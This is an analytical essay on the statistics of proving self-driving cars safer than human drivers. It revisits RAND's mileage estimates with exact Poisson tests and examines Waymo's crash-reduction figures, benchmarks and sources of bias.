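For a fleet 20% safer than human drivers, $\lambda$ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and $n$ is about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, we would expect 54 deaths at the human rate and 43 at the fleet's.

At 5 billion miles, a typical record only just passes, so about half of all records fail and the test has a statistical power of 50%. To raise the power to 80%, Kalra and Paddock replace 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, where 0.842 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 20% of a bell curve in one tail. This increases the required distance to 11.3 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars 518 years to drive.

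The same three calculations, with RAND's rates for reported injuries and reported crashes, give much shorter distances:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, after a record with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
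| 20% better than human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The imaginary fleet would need two months to drive the shortest injury distance and about seven years to drive the longest. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety", at least for deaths and injuries, and that test-driving seemed feasible only for assessing crash rates.

They also called their results optimistic, because they treated the human death rate as exactly known. Chance adds negligible uncertainty to a rate based on trillions of miles, so their better reason is that the rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It later rose again, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at around 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. At 1.4, the rule of three would require only 214 million miles.

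### The assumed improvement matters most

The 11 billion miles depend heavily on the assumption that the fleet is 20% safer. If $A$ is the improvement as a fraction, RAND's formula for 80% power becomes

$$n\approx\frac{6.19}{H}\cdot\frac{1-A}{A^2}$$

For small improvements, the required distance depends mostly on $A^2$, so halving the improvement more than quadruples the distance. For an improvement of 5%, Kalra and Paddock calculate a distance of 215 billion miles, which they call "almost ludicrous".

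The formula underestimates the miles needed to demonstrate large improvements. For an 80% improvement it gives 177 million miles, less than the 275 million needed even with no deaths. At the human rate, 177 million miles would produce 1.9 deaths on average and none 14% of the time, so even a record with no deaths would fail a test at the 5% level. The formula approximates the distribution of deaths with a bell curve, which is inaccurate when only one or two are expected. It also bases the threshold on the fleet's own standard error, although the risk of a false pass depends on how much the count would vary at the human rate.

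An exact Poisson test avoids both problems. We first decide how many deaths to allow. Then we find the distance at which a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of staying within that number. For a fleet whose true rate is 80% below the human one, this gives:

| Most deaths allowed | Expected deaths at the human rate | Miles | Chance that the fleet passes |
|---|---|---|---|
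| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million | 55% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million | 75% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million | 87% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million | 93% |

The smallest test with at least 80% power allows two deaths and takes about 580 million miles. We can repeat the search for other improvements and compare the results with RAND's formula:

| True improvement on human drivers | RAND's formula | Exact Poisson test |
|---|---|---|
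| 20% | 11 billion miles | 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 177 million | 580 million |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million |

RAND's headline figure was slightly too low for the improvement it assumed, but it is almost 20 times too high for a fleet that prevents 80% of deaths. A test is hard to plan because nobody knows the true improvement beforehand. A developer that hopes for 80% and achieves 50% will probably fail a 580-million-mile test, even though its cars are much safer than human drivers.

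A weaker claim needs fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock mention non-inferiority tests, which are designed to show only that the cars are at most slightly worse than human drivers. Suppose a regulator would tolerate a death rate up to 20% above the human rate, and the fleet's rate is 20% below the human rate. The test would then need under 4 billion miles for 80% power, compared with 13 billion to show that the fleet is better.

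### Counting deaths, crashes or vehicles

RAND's benchmark counts deaths, but one crash can kill several people, so Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, argues that it should count fatal crashes instead. Using 2015 figures, the website calculates a rate of 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which raises the minimum from 275 to 291 million miles. The effect is small, but the objection is right. Deaths in the same crash are also not independent, so the Poisson model fits fatal crashes better than it fits deaths.

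Another correction lowers the required mileage. The Waymo paper *Benchmarks for Retrospective ADS Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon et al., 2023) lists Kalra and Paddock among several researchers who compared crashes per mile for human drivers with crashed vehicles per mile for a driverless fleet. Nationally, it counts 41,719 passenger vehicles in fatal crashes over 2.1 trillion miles on surface streets, or 1.98 per 100 million miles, although its table prints the equivalent of 2.25. By the rule of three, a rate of 1.98 requires only 151 million miles without a fatal crash. Part of the difference from RAND's figure comes from leaving out freeways, where fatal crashes are rarer per mile.

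Scanlon et al. also calculated the distances needed for 80% power, using a stricter two-sided test. A fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes needs about 1 billion miles, and a fleet with three quarters of the human rate needs 4.9 billion. For a fleet with a tenth of the human rate, they give 187 million. This last figure is too low because they round the expected number of vehicles in fatal crashes down to a whole number, from 0.37 to zero. The chance of having none is 69%, so the test falls short of 80% power.

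### Passing the test without knowing the rate

With 580 million miles and a rate 80% below the human one, we expect only 1.26 deaths, so the relative standard error of the estimated rate is 89%. That may seem too imprecise for the exact test to prove anything.

Suppose one person dies over that distance. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of deaths then runs from 0.03 to 5.6, compared with 6.3 expected deaths for human drivers. The fleet's death rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.4% to 88% of the human rate. We can't tell whether the cars prevent nearly all deaths or only one in eight, but the whole interval is below the human rate.

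Measuring this fleet's death rate to within 20% would still take 96 deaths. At the fleet's low rate, that means 44 billion miles, about 76 times as many as the test needs. The test needs fewer miles because it only has to rule out one value, which is easier the further that value is from the true rate, while an estimate has to rule out everything outside a narrow band around the true rate.

This limits what a developer can claim after passing. The evidence may strongly support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers, while a figure such as "80% safer" is little more than a guess. Anyone predicting how many lives a national fleet would save needs such a figure.

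### Why other derivations give different numbers

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion about software that controls aircraft and nuclear plants in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), more than 20 years before the RAND study. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

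A convincing test needs more than one failure. In an appendix, Butler and Finelli ask how to distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often. To keep the chance of rejecting the good system at 5% and the chance of accepting the bad one at about 1%, the test has to continue until the third failure. With 10,000 copies of the good system, that takes 342 years.

They also looked for ways to avoid so much testing. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the trend. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from a program had cut its failure probability from 98% to 0.08% per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, we can multiply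 their small failure probabilities to get a tiny one. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent versions would. Testing whether very reliable versions fail independently would take as long as testing the whole system.

In *The Release of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, calculated the test distance needed on German motorways, where human drivers covered about 662 million kilometres per fatal accident. They found that a car twice as safe as human drivers would have to cover about ten times that distance, or 6.62 billion kilometres (4.1 billion miles), to have a 50% chance of showing at the 5% significance level that it was safer. An exact Poisson test gives a similar distance, over which human drivers would be expected to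 have between nine and ten fatal accidents. The same test would take less than a billion miles on roads with the death rate RAND used, because those roads are less safe than German motorways.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, estimates that it would take 30 million miles to show that a car matches human drivers, about a ninth of RAND's figure. The paper assumes one fatal accident per million hours at 30 miles an hour, or 3.3 per 100 million miles, which is about three times RAND's rate. It also uses $1/r$ where the rule of three has $3/r$. Together, these two choices explain the ninefold gap.

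Their own lemma shows that their 30 million miles are not really enough. If an accident has probability $p$ per hour, they prove, a test of $1/p$ hours will end without an accident at least 13.5% of the time, and the true chance is about 37%. A test of this length therefore often can't distinguish a system that has accidents from one that never does, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that "more than" a million hours are necessary.

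They also argue that society won't accept machines that are only as safe as people. Drawing on standards for airbags and aircraft, they propose a target 1,000 times stricter, which raises the required distance to 30 billion miles. They would restart the count after any change to the planning software.

In each case, the distance is a multiple divided by a rate. The table converts the NASA figures to miles at RAND's 25 miles an hour:

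| Derivation | Event rate, per 100 million miles | Multiple | Miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, human level | 3.3 | 1 | 30 million |
| Kalra and Paddock, no deaths | 1.09 | 3 | 275 million |
| Wachenfeld and Winner, twice as safe | 0.24 | 10 | 4.1 billion |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 1,000 times safer | 0.0033 | 1 | 30 billion |
| Butler and Finelli, one failure | 0.0004 | 1 | 250 billion |

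The multiples range only from 1 to 10, but the rates differ by a factor of about 8,000, so most of the disagreement is about how safe the system has to be and on which roads.

### Have large fleets overtaken the RAND figures?

In December 2025, the safety engineer Phil Koopman called the RAND study "a dated paper" (Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). He mostly objected that such calculations leave out factors such as software updates, changing roads and the choice of human benchmark. The study is also out of date in two ways that make its conclusion look too pessimistic.

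Fleets are now much larger than RAND's hypothetical 100 cars. Waymo's total was 170.7 million driverless miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million six months later. The increase is equivalent to about 200 million miles a year, nine times the pace of RAND's fleet. This growth has also made forecasts in years outdated. When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would take about 20 years to drive 300 million miles without a death. His mileage was right, and he said he was assuming the current pace. At the pace of early 2026, 300 million miles take 18 months.

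The improvement may also be much larger than 20%. In 2016, Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety (Fortune, 2016). This is true of deaths, but too sweeping for injuries. By the exact test, a fleet with 80% fewer injuries than RAND's human rate has an 87% chance of showing an improvement within 8.2 million miles. Scanlon et al., who count vehicles in injury crashes, give 12.9 million miles for a fleet with half the human rate. Within days of the RAND study's release, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), by Peter Bishop, an engineer at the safety consultancy Adelard, proposed looking at crashes instead of deaths. Bishop read off RAND's graph that this would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each.

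The same disagreement returned in late 2025. Jonathan Slotkin argued in the *New York Times* that Waymo's results, after roughly 100 million miles, resembled a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment clearly works. Michael Barnard replied in CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* that deaths occur only about once per 100 million miles, so strong confidence about them would take billions. Slotkin's comparison is reasonable for injuries and airbag deployments, because human drivers would have hundreds of them in 100 million miles. It does not extend to deaths, because even a record with no deaths would be too short to pass the test. But billions of miles are necessary only if the improvement is modest or if we want to measure the death rate. For an 80% improvement, 580 million miles would probably be enough.

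The distances above assume a single test at a distance chosen in advance. Medical researchers also set their stopping rules in advance, because someone who checks the data every month and stops at the first significant result has more than a 5% chance of a false positive.

In their RAND report, Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could prove "prior to releasing" their cars to consumers. Waymo collected most of its driverless miles by carrying passengers, after regulators had let it operate without such proof. Its record can show that the regulators' decision turned out well, but they didn't have that record when they had to decide. Test miles with a human supervisor can't fully replace it, because they don't test the system alone.

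*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) illustrates how little a developer knows at that stage. It describes a hypothetical, generous programme of 10 million miles of road tests, 100 million miles of recorded driving and 10 billion simulated miles based on those recordings. Suppose there are 50 kinds of deadly situation, each of which arises once in 5 billion miles. Together they kill someone every 100 million miles, about the rate for human drivers. Yet each has only a 2% chance of appearing in the recordings, so the developer would probably find at most one of the 50 before release, or two with some luck.

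RAND's argument is weaker where it calls the task impossible. Kalra and Paddock wrote that test-driving can't demonstrate safety in terms of deaths to any plausible standard, even for perfect cars. That conclusion depended on the size of the fleet. A thousand cars driving around the clock would cover 275 million miles in 15 months, which is expensive but possible. However, they would have to drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel, exposing other road users to an unproven system even if the cars carried no passengers. A new company with 100 cars would still need 12.5 years, because Waymo's miles are evidence only about Waymo's system.

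## What do the driverless miles so far show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that, compared with its human benchmarks, these cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse. These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the cars haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether fewer people die.

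Waymo updates these figures about every three months. The June data are the latest. They came out in September, when Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) covered them.

### Recovering the counts

Precision depends on the number of crashes, which Waymo's headline figures leave out but which we can calculate from two numbers it does give. Its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, a reduction of 82.12%. If the benchmark predicts $E$ crashes, then $0.8212\,E=841$, so $E$ is 1,024 and the cars had 183. The same calculation gives 80 airbag crashes against 437 expected, and 3 crashes with a serious injury or worse against 58 expected.

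Waymo also publishes the mileage, benchmark and reduction for each area, which allows a check. Every area's count should come out close to a whole number, and the counts should add up to the totals. They do:

| Area | Million miles | Any injury: actual / expected | Airbag: actual / expected | Serious: actual / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 / 180 | 28 / 122 | 1 / 9.5 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 / 553 | 26 / 159 | 2 / 33 |
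| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 / 167 | 19 / 83 | 0 / 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 / 68 | 5 / 49 | 0 / 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 / 56 | 2 / 24 | 0 / 1.9 |
| All | 271.3 | 183 / 1,024 | 80 / 437 | 3 / 58 |

San Francisco has 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected injury crashes, so its benchmark strongly affects the overall result. Waymo's injury rate varies much less between areas than the human rate does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and if the true rate were the same everywhere, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco mainly because the human benchmarks for the two cities are so different.

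### Where the crashes and benchmarks come from

Waymo's method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by its own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The study covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. The researchers took the crashes from companies' reports to NHTSA and the mileage from Waymo's website, then compared the resulting crash rates with human benchmarks based on police records. They say it was the first study of a driverless fleet to reach statistical conclusions about serious crashes and crashes that set off an airbag.

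*Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises an earlier Waymo study that found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. At Waymo's current crash rate, a fleet would have about five injury crashes over that distance, which gives a relative error of 46%. The distance has since grown 38-fold and the error has shrunk to 7%, but the estimated reduction has barely changed. IIHS, which isn't part of Waymo, found a similar reduction of 81% over about 50 million miles.

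Waymo counts a crash, regardless of fault, if something touched the Waymo car and the car was not legally parked. Police data leave out vehicles that were not touched and treat parked cars as fixed objects, so counting either kind of crash would bias the comparison with human drivers against Waymo. Staff also review video to find airbag deployments in third vehicles that the federal form does not cover.

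The federal form records alleged injuries, while the human benchmark uses injuries recorded by police. Waymo therefore requests the police report for any crash with an alleged serious injury or death. If the report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash as "unknown", so the count of three serious crashes could still rise. Two more would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 91%.

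In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules for minor crashes. A company must now report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000 or in certain other circumstances, such as when its own car hit something. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that no human benchmark follows the same rule, so the company stopped comparing its rate of all reported crashes with the human rate. The change should not affect the three main outcomes, because companies must still report all such crashes.

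To adjust the benchmarks for location, Waymo divides each city into small cells. If a share $w_i$ of its miles falls in cell $i$, where human drivers crash at rate $h_i$, the benchmark is

$$H=\sum_i w_i h_i$$

This is the rate human drivers would have if they spread their miles over the city as Waymo does. *Building Scientific Consensus*, by Scanlon and colleagues, describes how much the adjustment can matter. During early testing in San Francisco, Waymo's cars drove in areas with a lower human crash rate than the county average. After the commercial launch, the human crash rate for their mix of areas was more than 30% above the average.

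### Computing the exact intervals

Waymo uses exact Poisson intervals for its crash rates. For $K$ observed crashes, the lower limit is the expected count at which $K$ or more crashes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the expected count at which $K$ or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. For three crashes, these limits are 0.6 and 8.8. Unlike the usual estimate plus or minus two standard errors, this interval can't extend below zero.

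The percentage reduction requires a comparison of two counts, because the human benchmark is also based on a finite number of crashes. Suppose Waymo's cars drive $m_W$ miles at a true rate $r_W$, while human drivers cover $m_H$ miles at a rate $r_H$. If we pick one crash at random from the combined total, the chance that it is one of Waymo's is

$$q=\frac{r_W m_W}{r_W m_W+r_H m_H}$$

Given the combined total, Waymo's count therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard exact method for proportions, gives an interval for $q$. Rearranging the formula turns it into an interval for the ratio of the two rates:

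$$\frac{r_W}{r_H}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{m_H}{m_W}$$

As in the exam example, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Waymo gives an example with 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million driverless miles, compared with 17.8 billion human miles at 1.649 crashes per million. That makes about 29,000 human crashes, with a relative error of 0.6%, while the error for Waymo's 34 is 17%. We can therefore treat the benchmark as fixed and divide the limits for Waymo's count by the expected number of crashes:

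| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Relative error of the rate | 95% interval for the expected count | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 7% | 157 to 212 | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment | 80 | 11% | 63 to 100 | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58% | 0.6 to 8.8 | 85% to 99% |

The three rows are not independent confirmations, because a serious crash is also an injury crash and often sets off an airbag. The intervals also cover only random variation in the crash counts. Waymo acknowledges, for example, that it has no straightforward way to put an interval around its correction for unreported injury crashes.

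### A clear reduction in a poorly known rate

Three crashes in 271.3 million miles is one per 90 million, but the interval runs from one per 31 million to one per 438 million. We therefore don't know Waymo's serious-crash rate to within a factor of ten. Yet the reduction has a narrow interval, because even the highest plausible rate is far below the human one. With an error of $\sqrt{K}$ crashes and $E$ expected at the benchmark rate, the standard error of the reduction is about

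$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{E}$$

For serious crashes this is $\sqrt{3}/58$, or three percentage points. The 58% error in Waymo's rate comes to only three points because the rate itself is about 5% of the benchmark.

If the benchmark is right, the cars avoided between 49 and 57 serious crashes, a range narrow enough for estimating the benefit so far. The same data give a much less precise estimate of Waymo's own rate of serious crashes. Someone planning for the crashes that remain, such as an insurer, needs that rate and has to allow for a 14-fold range.

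Luck is unlikely to explain the low count. If Waymo's cars had serious crashes at the benchmark rate, the probability of three or fewer would be about two in a billion trillion. An error in the benchmark is a more realistic concern, but even if the true human rate were only a fifth of Waymo's benchmark, we would expect 11.6 serious crashes, and the probability of three or fewer would be 0.3%.

The reported reduction in serious crashes can easily shift by a percentage point or two. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave it as 94% at the end of March, after just over 220 million miles, with 47 fewer crashes than expected, which works out to three crashes against an expected 50. The cars then drove about 51 million more miles without another serious crash, and the reduction rose to 95%. One more crash would have lowered it to 93%. Neither result would show that the cars had become safer or more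 dangerous between March and June.

### What "100% fewer" means

Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it has had none there, but the true reduction could be much smaller. When a fleet has no crashes, the upper limit of the exact 95% interval is 3.7 expected crashes. (The rule of three gives 3.0 because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.) At the human rate, we would expect ten serious crashes in Los Angeles, so the data support a reduction of at least 63%. We would expect only 3.6 in Austin, just below the upper limit, and 1.9 in Atlanta, well below it, so neither city's reduction is statistically significant.

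Waymo made the same comparison for Atlanta in its June update. Its cars had no serious crashes, while human drivers would be expected to have had 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had no serious crashes 30% of the time. The Atlanta results for injury and airbag crashes are much stronger evidence, because human drivers would have had dozens of those crashes.

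Splitting the record by type of crash also reduces precision, though the largest differences remain clear:

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

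Kusano and colleagues estimated a 96% reduction in injuries from intersection crashes after 56.7 million miles, with an interval from 87% to 99%. After nearly five times that distance, the estimate is unchanged and the interval has narrowed to 94–98%.

Rear-end crashes fell much less, so they make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark. The 88 crashes in the table include some in which another driver hit the Waymo from behind. A driverless system can lower that risk by braking smoothly and predictably, but it can't control the driver behind.

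### Driving late at night

The benchmarks behind Waymo's main figures adjust for where its cars drive but not when, because they use traffic data averaged over the year. This probably makes the cars look less safe than they are. Human drivers do 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 am, when crash rates are several times the average, and Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that overnight driving makes up four times as large a share of Waymo's miles as of human miles.

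To correct for this, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, combined state crash records with hourly traffic data and compared the results with Waymo's first 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of drivers in general, depending on the outcome. Compared with these drivers, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer airbag crashes (80% to 93%) and 90% fewer serious crashes (78% to 100%).

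The upper limit of 100% must come from rounding or an approximation, because a fleet with a true rate of zero would have had no serious crashes. Otherwise the results agree well with the main figures. The adjustment matters more for the number of crashes avoided. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 359 injury crashes over those 127 million miles, 53% of them between 8 pm and 4 am.

### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference. It counts deaths in the "serious injury or worse" category instead. If that category left deaths out, a system that turned serious injuries into deaths would appear safer.

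At the 2023 national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect 3.4 deaths over Waymo's distance, slightly more than at the 2025 rate. Even a record of no deaths would therefore be close to the limit of what chance could plausibly produce.

These figures are only a rough guide because they count people killed, while Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes. Researchers can't convert Waymo's record into deaths using the federal reports alone, because the form gives only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people suffered it. The earlier Waymo benchmark of 1.98 passenger vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on American surface streets counts vehicles, as Waymo does. At that rate, we would expect 5.4 of Waymo's vehicles to have been in fatal crashes.

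At most three of the crashes Waymo has classified were fatal, because its cars had three serious crashes in all and that category includes deaths. News outlets reported two fatal crashes in 2025. In January, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, hit the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian, and a second vehicle then struck the rider. These are probably two of the three serious crashes, since all three took place in the same two areas.

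According to reports, neither crash began with a mistake by the Waymo. Both still count, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong. But the difference between two fatal crashes and the 5.4 expected is not statistically significant. A fleet with the benchmark rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 10% of the time, and three or fewer 22% of the time.

Indirect evidence suggests that the cars reduce deaths too. Scanlon and colleagues studied the 50 largest urban areas and found that the main types of fatal crash on surface streets were pedestrian, intersection and single-vehicle crashes. Waymo's injury crashes of those types are down by at least 93%. If deaths fell in the same proportion, the overall reduction would be large. But the deadliest crashes of a given type may not fall as much as that type does overall, and both reported fatal crashes began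 when someone hit stopped vehicles from behind, the kind of crash where Waymo's advantage is smallest. The cars more likely than not reduce deaths, but the size of the reduction is still a guess.

### When could Waymo test for fewer deaths?

The answer depends on the human benchmark and on how much safer the cars really are. The exact Poisson test from the previous section, with 80% power, needs 6.3 expected fatal crashes at the human rate if the cars prevent 80% of them. It needs 19.4 if they prevent half. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in each of the first two quarters of 2026, or roughly 4 million a week. At that constant pace, it would reach the required distances on these dates:

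| Human benchmark per 100 million miles | Cars prevent 80% of fatal crashes | Cars prevent 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.98 (vehicles in fatal crashes, surface streets) | 318 million miles, September 2026 | 980 million miles, late 2029 |
| 1.26 (the national death rate, as a lower stand-in) | 500 million miles, summer 2027 | 1.5 billion miles, mid-2032 |

If the higher benchmark is right and the cars are very safe, Waymo may already have enough miles. However, the shortest test allows only two fatal crashes, and Waymo has probably had two already, so a third would mean failing the test. Waymo's usual 95% intervals are slightly stricter than this test. With the higher benchmark, they would show a significant reduction after 365 million miles if the total stayed at two fatal crashes, or after 443 million if it rose to three. Waymo would reach those distances around December 2026 and spring 2027.

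The right benchmark could differ a lot from either figure in the table. Scanlon and colleagues combined the federal database of fatal crashes for 2023 with highway statistics and GPS traffic data, and found that most large urban areas had lower rates than the country as a whole. That suggests a benchmark below 1.98 for Waymo, but its cars do much of their driving late at night, when fatal crashes are more common. The benchmark also depends heavily on the city. According to Waymo, the national average for surface streets was about three times too high for Boston and three times too low for Memphis.

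With so few crashes, someone who chose the benchmark after seeing the record could probably get whichever answer they wanted. Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks and methods first and runs a comparison only once a power calculation shows that a significant result is possible. This is a sensible precaution, and it makes the fatal-crash benchmarks useful now, even though it is too early to test against them. To follow it fully, Waymo would also have to name the distance at which it will run the test and publish the result even if the cars fail.

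### Other driverless fleets

No other company has published enough data for the calculations above. In October 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* still described crash-rate studies as limited to operators that publish their mileage.

Outsiders can sometimes get mileage figures from state regulators. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used figures that Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, had filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo reported about a million driverless miles in its pilot programme, and Cruise about three quarters of a million in its pilot and early commercial service. Counting crashes of any severity, Waymo had about 14 per million miles and Cruise about 60. The relative error was about 27% for Waymo, with roughly 14 crashes, and 15% for Cruise, with roughly 45, so the difference between the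 companies was much too large to be due to chance.

Cruise's miles could show very little about serious injuries. At the crash rates in Waymo's current San Francisco benchmark, human drivers would be expected to have about five injury crashes over the distance Cruise drove, but only 0.3 serious-injury crashes. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024, so Cruise's record will never be long enough to give a reliable estimate of its serious-injury crash rate.

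By the rule of three, a new fleet would need to drive at least about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its injury rate is below the average human benchmark for Waymo's areas. For serious injuries, it would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash. A few dozen cars could drive 800,000 miles within a year.

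## Which errors remain however many miles are driven?

More driving reduces only random error, which comes from the small number of crashes and is the only kind of error that the Cramér–Rao bound describes. Systematic error, or bias, stays the same size however far the cars drive. It comes from comparing unlike things, such as a fleet that reports every scrape and human drivers who report about half of their crashes. Bias is now a bigger concern than random error for Waymo's injury results, though no known bias is large enough to account for them.

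### What a bias does to a confidence interval

Let $R$ be a fleet's true crash rate as a fraction of the human rate, and suppose that a flaw in the comparison multiplies every estimate of $R$ by $b$. With $\lambda$ expected crashes, the mean squared error relative to $R^2$ is

$$\frac{b^2}{\lambda}+(b-1)^2$$

Driving more miles shrinks the first term, the variance, but not the second, the squared bias. If the flaw makes every estimate 10% too high, the two terms are equal at 121 expected crashes, and beyond that most of the error comes from the bias.

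If an estimate is biased, more data can make its confidence interval misleading. With 183 injury crashes, Waymo's current total, a 95% interval calculated without correcting for a 10% bias covers the true value only about 75% of the time. With four times as many crashes, the interval is half as wide but still centred on the wrong value, so it covers the true value only 27% of the time.

We can judge whether a bias matters by calculating how large it would have to be to cancel the result. Waymo's benchmark predicts 1,024 injury crashes. That prediction would have to be 5.6 times too high for the cars to be only as safe as human drivers, and the prediction for serious injuries would have to be about 19 times too high.

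### Which crashes get counted

Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report any physical contact. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. Many don't report even these crashes, to protect their insurance premiums.

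To correct for the 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about, Waymo divides the human benchmark by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the benchmark would be 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the unreported share may differ between places. If it were half in Waymo's cities, the reduction would be 87%. Driving more miles will not narrow this range of 74% to 87%, which is wider than the 95% interval for random error (79% to 85%).

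The correction for unreported crashes is even less certain for minor crashes. Waymo's website gives two figures for the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60% and 69.7%, and attributes both to the same NHTSA study. Correcting with the first figure multiplies the human benchmark by 2.5, and correcting with the second multiplies it by 3.3.

Researchers can avoid much of the underreporting by counting only crashes with an airbag deployment or a serious injury, which drivers are less likely to hide. Some of these crashes still go unreported, so Waymo's benchmarks, which don't correct for this, probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are. These crashes are also rarer, so counting only them increases the random error.

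### The insurance institute's study

In *Rise of the machines*, three IIHS researchers (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) tried another approach. They read companies' written accounts of their crashes. For each crash, they ignored the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because companies file updates and two companies sometimes report the same crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then removed 239 that took place off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm touching a car. Two more had unusable narratives, which left 736.

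At least two of the three authors had to agree on how to code each case, and all three discussed any disagreements. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable, while a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. They coded 80 incidents as reportable and 79 as "maybe", and counted both groups, which works against the companies. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and 64 of those happened with no human driver.

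Waymo was the only company with published mileage. It had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. In the same urban areas, police recorded about 900,000 crash involvements for human drivers over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
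|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
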